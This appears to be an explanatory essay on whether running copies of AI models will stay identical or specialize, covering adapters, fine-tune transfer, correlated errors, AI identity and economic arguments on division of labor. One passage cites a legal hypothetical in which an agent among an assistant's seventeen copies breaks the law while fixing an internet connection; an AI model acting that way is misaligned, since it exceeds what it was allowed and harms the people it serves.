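# Specialization and division of labor among AI instances: will copies stay identical or become different?

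## What makes two AI instances the same or different?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. The leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient ways to retrain large models by the AI company Thinking Machines.

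A model's weights are data, so a developer can copy them onto as many computers as it can afford. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. The context is everything the instance receives as input, including its instructions, the conversation so far, any notes from earlier work, and the results its tools return. Two instances with the same weights and context will respond alike, apart from some randomness in how models pick their words. If their contexts differ, they can behave very differently even though their weights are identical.

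The term "running copy" is slightly misleading because a copy need not correspond to one piece of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes the physical instance, a particular chip running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in a single conversation. One chip can handle many conversations in parallel, and one conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California. People who talk about instances that learn, specialize or hold a job usually mean virtual instances.

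*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, which are instances that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, set them to work on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers, told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and imposed no other structure. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, and they finished in 28.7 hours. They all ran the same model and differed only in role, context and assigned task.

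It is unclear whether large groups of AI workers will remain identical. If they do, a developer can improve all of them by improving one model, any instance can take over from any other, and there is only one model to test. But a model trained mostly on biology might do biology better, or do it equally well at a smaller size and a lower price, and a group whose members make different mistakes might catch more of them. If those gains are large enough, economic pressure would produce many separate models, each with experience the others lack, instead of one model that pools everything its copies learn. How much a developer gives up by letting instances differ depends on what is different about them.

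### A ladder of differences

Suppose a company that makes laboratory software has one generalist model and needs three workers: a coder, a reviewer that looks for faults in the coder's programs, and a biologist that judges whether the results make biological sense. The company has four options, from lightest to heaviest.

| What differs | What the three still share | Can the company copy an update from one to the others? |
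|---|---|---|
| Context or role | All weights | Yes, by copying text |
| Adapter | The main weights, usually more than 99% of the total | Updates to the main weights reach all three, but the adapters may need retraining |
| Full fine-tune | A common ancestor | Sometimes, between close relatives |
| Separately trained model | Similar training data and methods | No, only by training again |

Instructions alone can make copies behave quite differently. *Create custom subagents*, from Anthropic's manual for its programming tool Claude Code, shows how to set up a reviewer with a short text file. The file gives the reviewer's name, when to call on it, the tools it may use (in the example, it can read and search files but not edit them) and a few lines of instructions. The reviewer then works in its own context. When someone edits the file, Claude Code picks up the change within a few seconds, and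 the next reviewer to start follows the new version. The company could turn the coder into a reviewer by giving it the same file. And if the coder discovers that a database cuts off long gene names, it can write a note for the biologist.

The main limit at this level is context space, because instructions and notes take up room that the work itself needs. Claude Code shows a warning once the descriptions of a user's helpers exceed 15,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Job titles alone don't show whether a coder and a reviewer have the same weights, because the file can name a different, cheaper model for the reviewer.

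An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared model behaves while the main weights stay as they were. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common kind, low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the input. If W₀ is one of these matrices and x is its input, the adapted model computes

h = W₀x + BAx

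where W₀ stays frozen and training adjusts only A and B. The saving comes from their shapes. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r can be tiny. In GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights, d is 12,288. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, whereas B and A together hold 98,304 when r is 4. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for 100 complete retrained models.

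The three workers' adapters can therefore sit beside a single copy of the main weights, and one server can answer requests for all three in the same batch. *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026) used this principle to build a catalog of a million adapter versions. However, updates are harder to share among the workers than they are with instructions. A better biologist adapter doesn't help the coder, because replacing the coder's adapter with it would produce a second biologist. An improvement to the main weights could benefit all three, but each adapter is tied to the version of the weights it was trained on (Mind Lab's system checks that they match before loading an adapter), so the company would normally expect to retrain the adapters too.

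Thinking Machines found that adapters learned as well as full retraining did on small and medium-sized datasets, but less efficiently once the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers, even the smallest adapter (r = 1) was enough. The company attributes this to how little information the rewards carry. About 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each supply roughly 320,000 bits of right-or-wrong signal, and the smallest adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, has 3 million weights to store it. By that reasoning, an adapter would probably be enough for a coding model that practices against automatic tests, while a biology model that has to absorb an enormous literature might need more.

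A full fine-tune is further training that can change all of a model's weights, and the term also refers to the resulting model. With three full fine-tunes, the company would have three models, each as large as the original and each needing its own testing. If it kept training them separately, it would have three lineages, which are separate lines of models descended from a common ancestor.

Copying an update between related models sometimes works. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) calculated how fine-tuning had changed one model's weights and added that difference to another version of the model. Adding the Llama 3.0 difference to Llama 3.1 raised the newer model's score on a school mathematics test from 56.6% to 79.8%, with no further training. Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 scored 86.5%.

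How well a fine-tuning change transfers depends heavily on how far apart the two models are. Lin and colleagues also took five snapshots of another model, OLMo 2, from different points in its original training. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on the same test. Adding the fine-tuning change from the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the change from the earliest snapshot cut the score to 19.6%. The snapshots came from a single training run and all the fine-tuning used the same mathematics data, so the experiment is only suggestive about coders and biologists. Still, it is plausible that a fix for one specialist gets harder to copy to another the longer the two train apart.

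If the company trains its biology model from scratch or buys it from another developer, the two models' weights do not correspond, so adding or subtracting them is not useful. An improvement in one model can then be transferred to the other only through more training, such as distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

### Differences inside one set of weights

Training can produce specialists that share the same weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, an essay on AI safety, describes a model trained in two kinds of context. It is rewarded for writing code that passes tests in one, and for writing critiques that humans rate highly in the other. As long as the model can tell the two contexts apart, its behavior in each will follow the rewards used there, and the essay suggests it could be useful to think of the result as two agents. The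 company's coder and reviewer could be specialists of this kind. The essay also treats memory separately from weights, since identical instances may have no notes in common and quite different models may work from the same notes.

Many current models are also divided internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the experts still share much of the model, since all tokens pass through the same attention layers, which carry information from earlier text to later text, and every expert reads from and writes to the same running record of the computation. The coder and the biologist might activate different experts at a given moment, but each has all of the experts available, and the developer updates and ships the whole as one model.

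### Dividing the work and making different mistakes

One reason to want a varied team is division of labor, where each member does a different part of the job. For example, a coder writes the program and a biologist interprets the output. Anthropic's 1,000 provers divided their labor in this way, even though they all had the same weights.

The other is error diversity, which concerns agents that do the same part of the job. Suppose the company puts three reviewers on one program, and each misses one bug in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given bug about one time in a thousand. If they all miss the same bugs, the group will still miss one in ten, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses two terms from ecology for this distinction. Functional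 diversity widens what a group can do, and response diversity is variation in how members with the same function react to a disturbance, which makes backups useful.

Instances of one model tend to make the same errors because whatever training left out of the weights is missing from all of them, though randomness and different contexts help somewhat. Using separately trained models also helps, but less than their separate origins would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on a public leaderboard and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong. This rate of agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company. It was also higher for more accurate models, which suggests that progress may not make models more independent.

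*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies, on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate how many quirks the models share, because any two sensible forecasters who give an event a 30% chance will make the same error when it happens. Overlapping training data probably still causes some of the agreement, since all three companies train on large parts of the public internet.

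Tieman and Markou studied 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They scored each pair on how often both gave the same wrong answer, adjusted so that zero is the level expected by chance. They also measured how similar each pair's writing was, based on how well a compression program could exploit the patterns the two shared. The pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167, and the least similar averaged 0.086. Greater variety went with fewer shared failures, but even the least similar models failed together more often than chance would predict.

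### What counts as one AI

People also disagree about which of these things is the individual. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of around 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees that grow from one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth. Kulveit argues that the individual in AI could similarly be a single conversation, the model behind all the conversations that run on the same weights, or a model family that keeps its name and character through updates. Characters and sets of weights don't correspond one to one, because one set can support several characters, and a developer could probably recreate a character by fine-tuning a different model. Kulveit also suggests that it may sometimes be useful to treat all current AIs as one loose collective,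 since they learn from similar data by similar methods.

*The Artificial Self*, a later essay on AI identity, adds another candidate, the model together with its tools, prompts and memory. Beckmann and Butlin defend the single conversation as a strong candidate but take two views based on character just as seriously. The choice could matter in court. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection. One of the agents involved then breaks the law, and they ask whether the assistant and its copies should count legally as one agent or eighteen. The software company's three fine-tunes would be three AIs on the model view but might be one on the family view. Anyone with access to the files can check whether their weights have diverged, which is a separate and easier question.

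## Who expects AI copies to specialize, and who expects them to pool what they learn?

Before today's language models existed, people were already arguing about whether copied minds would specialize, mostly in blog posts, forum threads and position papers. Few of them say whether by specialization they mean different weights, different instructions or different parts of one model, and some of the disagreement disappears once this is clear.

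### Clans of copies

The economist Robin Hanson considered this question for brain emulations, or ems. An em is a hypothetical computer simulation of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Anyone who has an em can copy it, and Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. Copies of the same person would have strong reasons to help each other, so some futurists expect clans to cooperate far better than human groups do, and expect that cooperation to transform the economy.

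Hanson disagrees, mainly because of what happened to family clans. Farming societies relied on them heavily, since people who live, work and marry together for generations have good reasons to cooperate. Industrial economies mostly suppressed clans because industry needs people to move to cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers in the same firm, whereas strong clans keep people in place and give jobs to relatives. Rich societies gave up a working source of cooperation because flexibility and specialization were worth more, and Hanson expects em societies to do the same. A clan of copies would have even more reason than a family to favor its own, and a firm that relied on one clan would have to put the same person in every job, including those that suited that person badly.

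One reader of this argument doubted that cooperation and specialization conflict, since a person's hand is specialized and still cooperates with the eye. Hanson's case also assumes that copies would favor one another at the firm's expense, and that a mind badly suited to a job stays that way. Both assumptions fit ems better than language models. An em inherits one person's loyalties and talents, which may be hard to improve. In *Variations*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the range of workable tweaks to em minds to grow only slowly after an early burst, and perhaps to add little value. A developer, by contrast, can retrain a language model on whatever the job requires.

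The book also describes something closer to pooling. An employer can pay once to train an em for a job, then copy it as often as it likes. Employers also learn over time which clans are best at which jobs, and *Variations* gives this as one reason the top few clans would slowly take a larger share of the work and capital. If one clan makes the best accountants, for example, most firms would eventually hire its copies. Accountants would still differ from surgeons, but accountants across the economy would become more alike. The number of lineages would then depend on how many jobs have a different best worker, and it could be quite small.

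### If AIs can copy skills, why would they specialize?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, thinks Hanson and like-minded economists rely on an assumption that will fail for AIs. He argues that trade and specialization matter mainly when there are many individuals with different skills that they can't easily pass on. For example, a patient pays a surgeon because the surgeon can't simply hand over the skill. Animals copy their genes but not their brains, and specialization is common among them. It is also common among humans, who can teach through language but can't copy themselves directly. AIs could copy whole minds and exchange information at very high bandwidth, so he tentatively expects little specialization and a lot of centralization, possibly ending in a single individual.

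One of the writers he was criticizing replied that AIs will be hard to count. Most will have no body and will share information easily, so counting them will be like counting the units in an ant colony. Each ant is a unit and so is the colony, and the right answer depends on why someone is asking. This reply weakens the step from "AIs will share a great deal" to "there will be one AI". The ant comparison also illustrates that members of a single unit can do very different jobs, though it doesn't show that AIs will specialize.

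The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* gives a fuller argument for pooling. It answers Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who wrote that people overrate individual intelligence and that most innovations come from cooperation and competition. The essay's author sees markets, contracts and institutions as workarounds for the limits of human brains. People learn slowly, can't pass on much of what they know, and can't practice law and medicine at the same time. An AI that had mastered contract law could send the relevant weights to another AI, like a file. The author therefore thinks economists should ask why AIs would stay separate enough to need trade.

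Sending weights as a file is easy if the receiving AI takes the whole model. Adding one skill to a model that has meanwhile learned other things is harder, as Lin and colleagues' experiment with snapshots suggested. A commenter on the essay compared the problem to software, where programmers can copy a function from someone else's project but still have to do the work of integrating it and worry about what else it might do.

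The essay also claims that the leading general models are the best available at nearly everything AI does well, with minor exceptions such as Go. I'd put this empirical claim at the center of its case if the rest were in doubt.

Specialist systems sometimes beat general models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, but the author says their lead disappears within months. The author sees this as an example of the bitter lesson, Rich Sutton's observation that methods which exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. If that is right, a developer should usually put as much compute and data as it can into one model.

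The most serious replies concern what an AI learns on the job. Future models may keep adjusting their weights as they work, which researchers call continual learning. Two instances that started out identical would then diverge, and developers might no longer be able to move a single skill between them, although they could still clone a whole instance. Or each instance might keep a career's worth of notes in context. Its notes on one skill could then depend on the rest of its experience and make less sense to another instance, whose own context would eventually fill up anyway.

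Commenters also pointed out that a frontier model is best at nearly every job, but not at all of them at once, because each job needs its own context, such as a company's internal documents. The author answered that this context is small, because people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and some of what they learn is general professional knowledge that an AI would already have. A summary would usually cover the rest. One commenter suggested that the answer depends on whether important new contexts appear at least as fast as models gain the capacity to learn them. This commenter guessed that they will, and so expected a model that can quickly learn any job but doesn't know every job at once. Workers that learn their jobs from notes would still be copies with identical weights, but continual training on different jobs would make their weights diverge.

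### Can a million copies stay in step?

devrandom (2024), a pseudonymous writer, estimated the size of a pooled workforce in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. Training a large model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. One such chip can generate about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 50 instances at 40 tokens a second each. The cluster could therefore run 24,000 × 50 = 1.2 million instances as soon as training finished. devrandom assumed that the same ratio would hold for a model with human-level abilities. Its instances would probably collaborate better than humans, because each could understand what the others wrote and any fine-tune would work on all of them.

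A commenter objected that fine-tunes don't combine in this way. Fine-tuning a model on one task makes it slightly worse at many others. That isn't a big problem for a few light fine-tunes, but it probably means that nobody could merge a million separately fine-tuned models into one model of the same size that does all million tasks equally well. A model with 7 billion 32-bit weights can hold at most 28 gigabytes of information, and once it is full, new information has to replace old.

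The same commenter thought that running identical instances wastes predictive power. They expected that a 70-billion-weight model trained only on GenBank, a 20-terabyte database of genetic sequences, would predict the next letter of a genome better than a model of the same size trained on GenBank plus 14 terabytes of code from GitHub.

The reason is that models learn patterns roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction across the whole dataset, which depends on how strong the pattern is and how often it occurs. In English text, about one word in 100,000 is "literally", and "crying" follows it about seven times as often as "sobbing" does. That ratio varies with the date of the text, and the objector calculated that learning how it varies would improve a model's predictions by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per word. If genetic data makes up only 1% of a mixed dataset, a model can learn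 an enormous number of patterns this minor before it learns an important fact about mammalian genomes. A model trained only on genomes would have only other facts about genomes to learn first.

This seems right, but the effect would be much weaker in the objector's own example, where GenBank supplies 20 of the 34 terabytes (59%). The objector also gave no measurement of how much the mixed model would lose.

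Another commenter replied that fine-tunes can clearly be combined, because large-scale training already combines them. A fine-tune consists of weight updates computed from batches of data, and developers routinely compute such updates on thousands of processors at once, many of them working from slightly outdated weights. Training "an" AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, really means training something like 512 instances whose updates feed into one model.

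The commenter then described how a fleet could stay in sync. Millions of instances would do their ordinary work. About once every tens of thousands of computing steps, an instance would meet something new or difficult and send a few kilobytes of text to a central trainer running on a few thousand chips. The trainer would learn from these cases and keep sending out updates, each megabytes in size. Apart from some stragglers, every instance would stay within hours of the latest version.

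This is the most concrete proposal for pooling in the debate, and it avoids the merging problem because the instances send in examples and the center does all the training. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the processors in an ordinary training run all draw on the same mix of data. The objector worried about tasks as different as reading genomes and writing code, where one model has to divide its capacity. The defender of pooling doubted that specialists would have much of an advantage, and saw the belief that they would as part of a general prejudice against scaling.

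The defender also conceded that a protein-only model and a Python-only model might be unable to share updates with each other, though each could still share them with other models in its own family.

would leave room for most of what the specialization side predicts, namely several lineages, each with a huge number of identical instances. Others who defended the post went partway too. One suggested splitting the population into specialists if its sameness turned out to be a weakness. Another argued that most of what a million workers discover isn't worth putting into weights at all. An instance that searches one area and finds nothing can report this in a few words, and a single shared fine-tune every hour or so could cover the rest.

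The objector expected designs such as mixture-of-experts to outperform attempts to get more out of single giant models, and said that if models kept growing while staying monolithic, this would be pretty definitive evidence against their view. Many current models do use mixture-of-experts, so the prediction has held up reasonably well. But it is only weak evidence about whether copies will specialize, since a million instances of one such model would still be identical.

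### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, also start from limited capacity in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want the field to aim for systems that learn important tasks quickly, instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. A system has limited weights, computation and energy, and can devote more of them to each task if it covers fewer. They therefore doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will match a specialist at either.

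Those who expect specialization draw support from several fields. In biology, a generalist organism has traits suited to many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. In markets, buyers pass over products that cost too much or do the buyer's task too poorly. In machine learning, tasks that share structure can help each other, but unrelated tasks sometimes compete for capacity or pull the weights in conflicting directions, a problem researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, made dramatic gains with a design and training aimed at one scientific problem.

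They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem. This is weaker support than it looks, because the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people pay for have a lot in common. The theorem rules out a perfect generalist, but it doesn't show whether a company's AI coder and AI biologist should have separate weights. Negative transfer, where training on one task hurts performance on another, is much more relevant, and researchers can measure its size.

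Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had publicly rejected LeCun's view in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They hold that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, human brains are extremely general because they could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these. They argue that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory and attention are finite, and that humans feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet programs that aren't especially hard to write play far better.

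Both sides could be right, because Hassabis is talking about what a mind could learn with unlimited resources, while the case for specialists is about how best to use limited ones. An AI could be fully general in his sense and still need more resources than a specialized system to predict how proteins fold.

Both camps appeal to the bitter lesson, and they disagree more sharply about what it implies. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that computation beats human knowledge of a subject, but they distinguish knowing about a domain from concentrating on it. They argue that as computing power grows, the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from training on proteins in particular. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* takes the lesson to mean that training on everything works better than specializing.

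Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a combined system might match the specialist if it specializes internally, for instance through mixture-of-experts routing. They reasonably cite such models as evidence that specialization works, but internal specialization gives a developer no reason to maintain separate models. Their argument therefore gives reason to expect separate lineages only where internal specialization falls short.

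### A market of cheaper agents

Businesses could also choose specialists because they cost less, even if a generalist did every job just as well. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that a frontier model is far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, custom models might still cost slightly less. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand to produce countless specialized agents, and software to route each task to a suitable one. General intelligence might then first appear as a "patchwork", in which no single agent can do everything but the network can. They build on Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that very capable AI is more likely to come from many services, each limited to its own task, than from a single agent.

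Tomašev and colleagues' main example is a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyze trends. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. But these agents differ mostly in their tools, and all four could be instances of one model. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents may be copies of a single base model, and count this as an advantage because it reduces conflicts within the group. They also describe how scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and sequence of steps, often improves an agent in one domain and makes it worse elsewhere, so copies can specialize without any change to their weights. A patchwork could therefore consist entirely of copies, and the prediction that it will contain different models rests mainly on the argument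 from price.

The price argument for specialization depends on how long specialists stay cheaper. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a generalist that costs twice as much as a specialist will reach the specialist's current price in six months. The specialist should get cheaper too, but only if somebody keeps updating it, which may not be worthwhile for a small market.

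Specialized copies might also be temporary. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company run by a central model that constantly creates specialized copies of itself through distillation and reabsorbs what they learn. Patel gives the overall picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. The copies would differ in function, tacit knowledge and complex skills, which probably take many weights to store. They would share most facts, because facts take few weights to store. A 7-billion-weight Llama model stores more about particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows, and 7 billion weights is under 1% of a trillion-weight model.

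Patel compares this to the body, where every cell stores the whole genome but uses only part of it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, also uses cells as an analogy in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk. A bacterium has to do everything for itself, whereas a liver cell can specialize in the liver's work. Millidge thinks that if AIs merged into larger minds, the parts of those minds could specialize far more than individual humans can, because other parts would handle everything else.

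Cells copy their genomes almost perfectly and still specialize to an extreme degree, which is a problem for Gietelink Oldenziel's argument. They are just as much a problem for the view that specialization produces separate lineages, because a liver cell and a nerve cell have nearly the same genome and differ in which parts of it are active. This is more like one set of weights used in different roles than a family of fine-tunes.

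Millidge's other example is plankton, which do form separate lineages. They compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the rest. This is because energy spent on one ability is unavailable for another, each species creates niches for others, and when a species becomes common, its rivals benefit from specializing in countering it. Whether AIs end up more like cells or more like plankton may depend on who owns them. Patel's copies all work for one firm, which can order them to share what they learn, while competing firms have good reasons to keep what their models learn to themselves.

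### How specialized are AI teams now?

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of identical models can gain anything beyond the benefits of parallel work. They think human groups outperform individuals mainly because many people can work in parallel and because specialists can achieve things together that a uniform group can't. In present AI teams, they find, specialization is often superficial. It usually comes from giving a generalist different prompts, or from generalists dividing up the work among themselves, and the gains often come from parallel work. Anthropic's 1,000 provers fit this description well.

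They also describe how specialization could become more important. If it saves resources, a group can use the savings to grow, and a larger group can support narrower specialists, who save even more. Their human example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he also had to farm or hunt for food. The example shows the value of dividing labor, but dividing labor doesn't obviously require different minds, since one of two identical Einsteins could farm while the other did physics.

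Today's shallow specialization, in which copies differ by prompt rather than by training, is only weak evidence that copies will pool what they learn in the long run. Writing a prompt is much cheaper than training a model, so developers would probably start with prompts even if trained specialists would eventually do better.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this debate comes down to a few factual claims:

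- Learning unrelated tasks costs a model a lot of performance. Goldfeder and colleagues and the GenBank objector believe this, while defenders of pooling think the cost is small or that larger models will overcome it.
- Specialists keep their lead after the next general model comes out. The author of *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* says they lose it within months.
- A single model can get most of the benefit of specialization through internal routing. If so, copies can stay identical even if specialization is as valuable as its supporters say.
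- A central trainer can absorb what very different workers learn without forgetting older skills. Patel's firm and the fleet that stays hours behind the latest version both need this to be true.
- What an AI has to learn for a particular job fits into notes. If it has to go into the weights, instances in different jobs will diverge.
- Specialists are enough cheaper to run that the savings pay for training, testing and updating them. Tomašev and colleagues expect small savings to be enough.
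- Groups of identical instances miss out on gains that varied groups would get. Genewein and colleagues regard this as unknown.

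## Which reasons for the division of labor survive when workers can be copied?

Economists' classic explanations of the gains from specialization were about workers who could not be copied. Copying removes some of these reasons for dividing labor and leaves others mostly intact.

### Practice, switching and tools

Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) begins with a pin factory. An untrained worker could hardly make one pin a day, and certainly not twenty. Ten workers who shared out the steps, with one drawing the wire, another straightening it and another cutting it, made about 48,000 a day between them. Smith's chapter *The Division of Labor* gives three causes for the increase: people get quicker at an operation they repeat, they lose less time moving between kinds of work, and they invent machines that save labor.

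Smith used nail-making to show the value of practice. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day. One who made nails among other things managed 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work made over 2,300 each. The second blacksmith was presumably slower than the boys because he had spent time on other products instead of nails. A developer can train a model on nails, horseshoes and hinges for as long as each requires, and every copy then has all of the practice. Practice is as valuable as before, but copies don't have to specialize in one product to get it.

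Smith's example of time lost in switching tasks was a country weaver who also farmed. He had to walk from the loom to the field, and he usually dawdled before settling down to the new task. An AI instance that switches jobs loses time to reading instead. Suppose two jobs each need 200,000 tokens of background documents. An instance that switches between them ten times a day, starting with an empty context each time, reads 2 million tokens of background a day. Two instances that each keep to one job read 400,000 in total. This gain from dividing labor requires different contexts but not different weights. It shrinks if the developer saves the computation from an earlier reading and reloads it. Separate weights can make switching slower, because a server may have to load another model before it can change jobs.

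Smith argued that specialized workers invent better tools, and gave the example of a boy whose job was to open and close a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string to the valve so that the engine would work it and he could play. Long attention to one operation may help an AI instance find shortcuts too, but it would write them as scripts, which any other instance can run. Smith also credited some inventions to "philosophers" who observed everything and combined distant ideas. A generalist that knows every trade seems better placed to do that than a specialist.

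### Why identical copies have no comparative advantage

David Ricardo's explanation of trade starts from differences between the parties. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Portugal needs the labor of 80 men for a year to make a unit of wine and 90 to make a unit of cloth, while England needs 120 and 100. Portugal is better at both, but in a passage that the Future of Freedom Foundation reprints, Ricardo explains that it should still import English cloth, because its labor obtains more cloth by making wine and trading it. For each unit of wine it makes, Portugal gives up 80/90 = 0.89 units of cloth, and England gives up 120/100 = 1.2. If they trade one unit for one, Portugal gets its cloth for the labor of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets its wine for 100 instead of 120.

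Two identical instances have the same ratio, so neither can gain by trading with the other. Comparative advantage doesn't straightforwardly apply to a strong model and a weak one either. Ricardo assumed that labor and capital mostly stay in their own countries, and remarked that it would be better to make both goods in Portugal if England's labor and capital moved there. A company can make a similar move by shutting down the weak model and using its chips to run more copies of the strong one. It should keep the weak model only for jobs where that model does more work per unit of computing, which is an absolute advantage.

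Differences between workers can also result from specialization. Smith thought that a philosopher and a street porter differ mainly because of habit and education. Econlib similarly argues that when countries specialize in an industrial economy, they create a cost advantage where none existed before. An instance that has spent the morning reading a company's code is likewise the best choice for fixing it in the afternoon. But its advantage lies in its context, which the company could copy to give another instance the same advantage.

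### Spreading the cost of learning

Rosen (1983) argued in *Specialization and Human Capital* that even identical people should specialize, because learning a skill takes the same investment however often they use it. The return is therefore highest for someone who uses the skill all the time. Garicano and Hubbard (2004), in *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, quote a 2002 address in which Rosen called this "the most important reason by far" for specialization in the economy as a whole.

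Copying also weakens this reason more than any other. Suppose there are 1,000 workers and two jobs, each of which takes a year to learn.

| | Every worker learns both jobs | Half the workers learn each job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 2,000 worker-years | 1,000 worker-years |
| 1,000 instances | 2 training runs | 2 training runs |

Specializing saves the people 1,000 worker-years, and with m jobs it would save them 1,000 × (m − 1). It saves the developer nothing, because the developer has to train each skill once whether it puts both skills into one model and copies it 1,000 times or makes two models and copies each 500 times.

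Specialists could even cost more to train than a generalist. Suppose two jobs require the same general training, which costs G, and each job adds a further F. One model with both skills costs G + 2F, while two specialists trained from scratch cost 2G + 2F. Fine-tuning both specialists from a common base model lowers their total cost to G + 2F, the same as the generalist.

Rosen's point about heavy use still holds, but for the whole group of copies instead of each worker. A lawyer who learns both tax law and divorce law leaves one skill idle while using the other. If a model has a million conversations a day and only 1% concern tax, its instances use their knowledge of tax 10,000 times a day. The developer can recover the cost of the training without any instance specializing. Garicano and Hubbard explain that some lawyers remain generalists because nobody can predict which kinds of case will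 come in. These lawyers have steadier work but use each piece of knowledge less. A model's developer can have the same flexibility while paying for the extra learning only once.

*On the Origins of Comparative Advantage* (Costinot 2009) gives a small example in which the effect can be calculated. Identical workers on an island have 300 days each. They need one day to learn each task, and a pin takes 10 tasks while a computer takes 100. Each worker has a 10% chance of doing nothing, and two partners who split the tasks produce nothing unless both deliver. A lone computer-maker spends 100 days learning and has 200 left, which are worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 days on average. Partners spend 50 days each on learning, so each has 250 left, worth 0.81 × 250 = 202.5 on average. Computer-makers therefore do better in pairs. Pin-makers have less to learn and do better alone, averaging 261 days compared with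 about 239 each in a pair.

In Costinot's example, specialization helps only because it saves time on learning. Suppose the workers are copies of one who already knows all 100 tasks, so none of them has to spend time learning. Then, for both computers and pins, working alone is worth 0.9 × 300 = 270 days and working in pairs is worth 0.81 × 300 = 243. If the copies always failed on the same occasions, the pairs would also reach 270, but no more.

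### Coordination costs

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, built a more general model that weighs the gains from specialization against the cost of working together. A team of n identical workers splits a job into n equal parts. Each worker spends some time getting better at one part and the rest of the time doing it. In their main example, output per worker before coordination costs is

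B = A·Hᵞ·nᶿ

where A is a constant, H is general knowledge, γ measures how much general knowledge helps, and θ measures how much time spent learning a task improves a worker's performance on it. If θ is 0.5, a team of four produces twice as much per worker as four people who each do the whole job.

Coordination costs also rise with n, because people in larger teams have more reason to shirk, more chances to hold out for a bigger share, and more ways to misunderstand each other. The best team size is where a slightly larger team would add as much to costs as to output. Becker and Murphy reject Smith's view that the size of the market is the main limit on specialization. They point out that any large city has many pediatricians with nearly the same skills, who could specialize further if market size were all that held them back.

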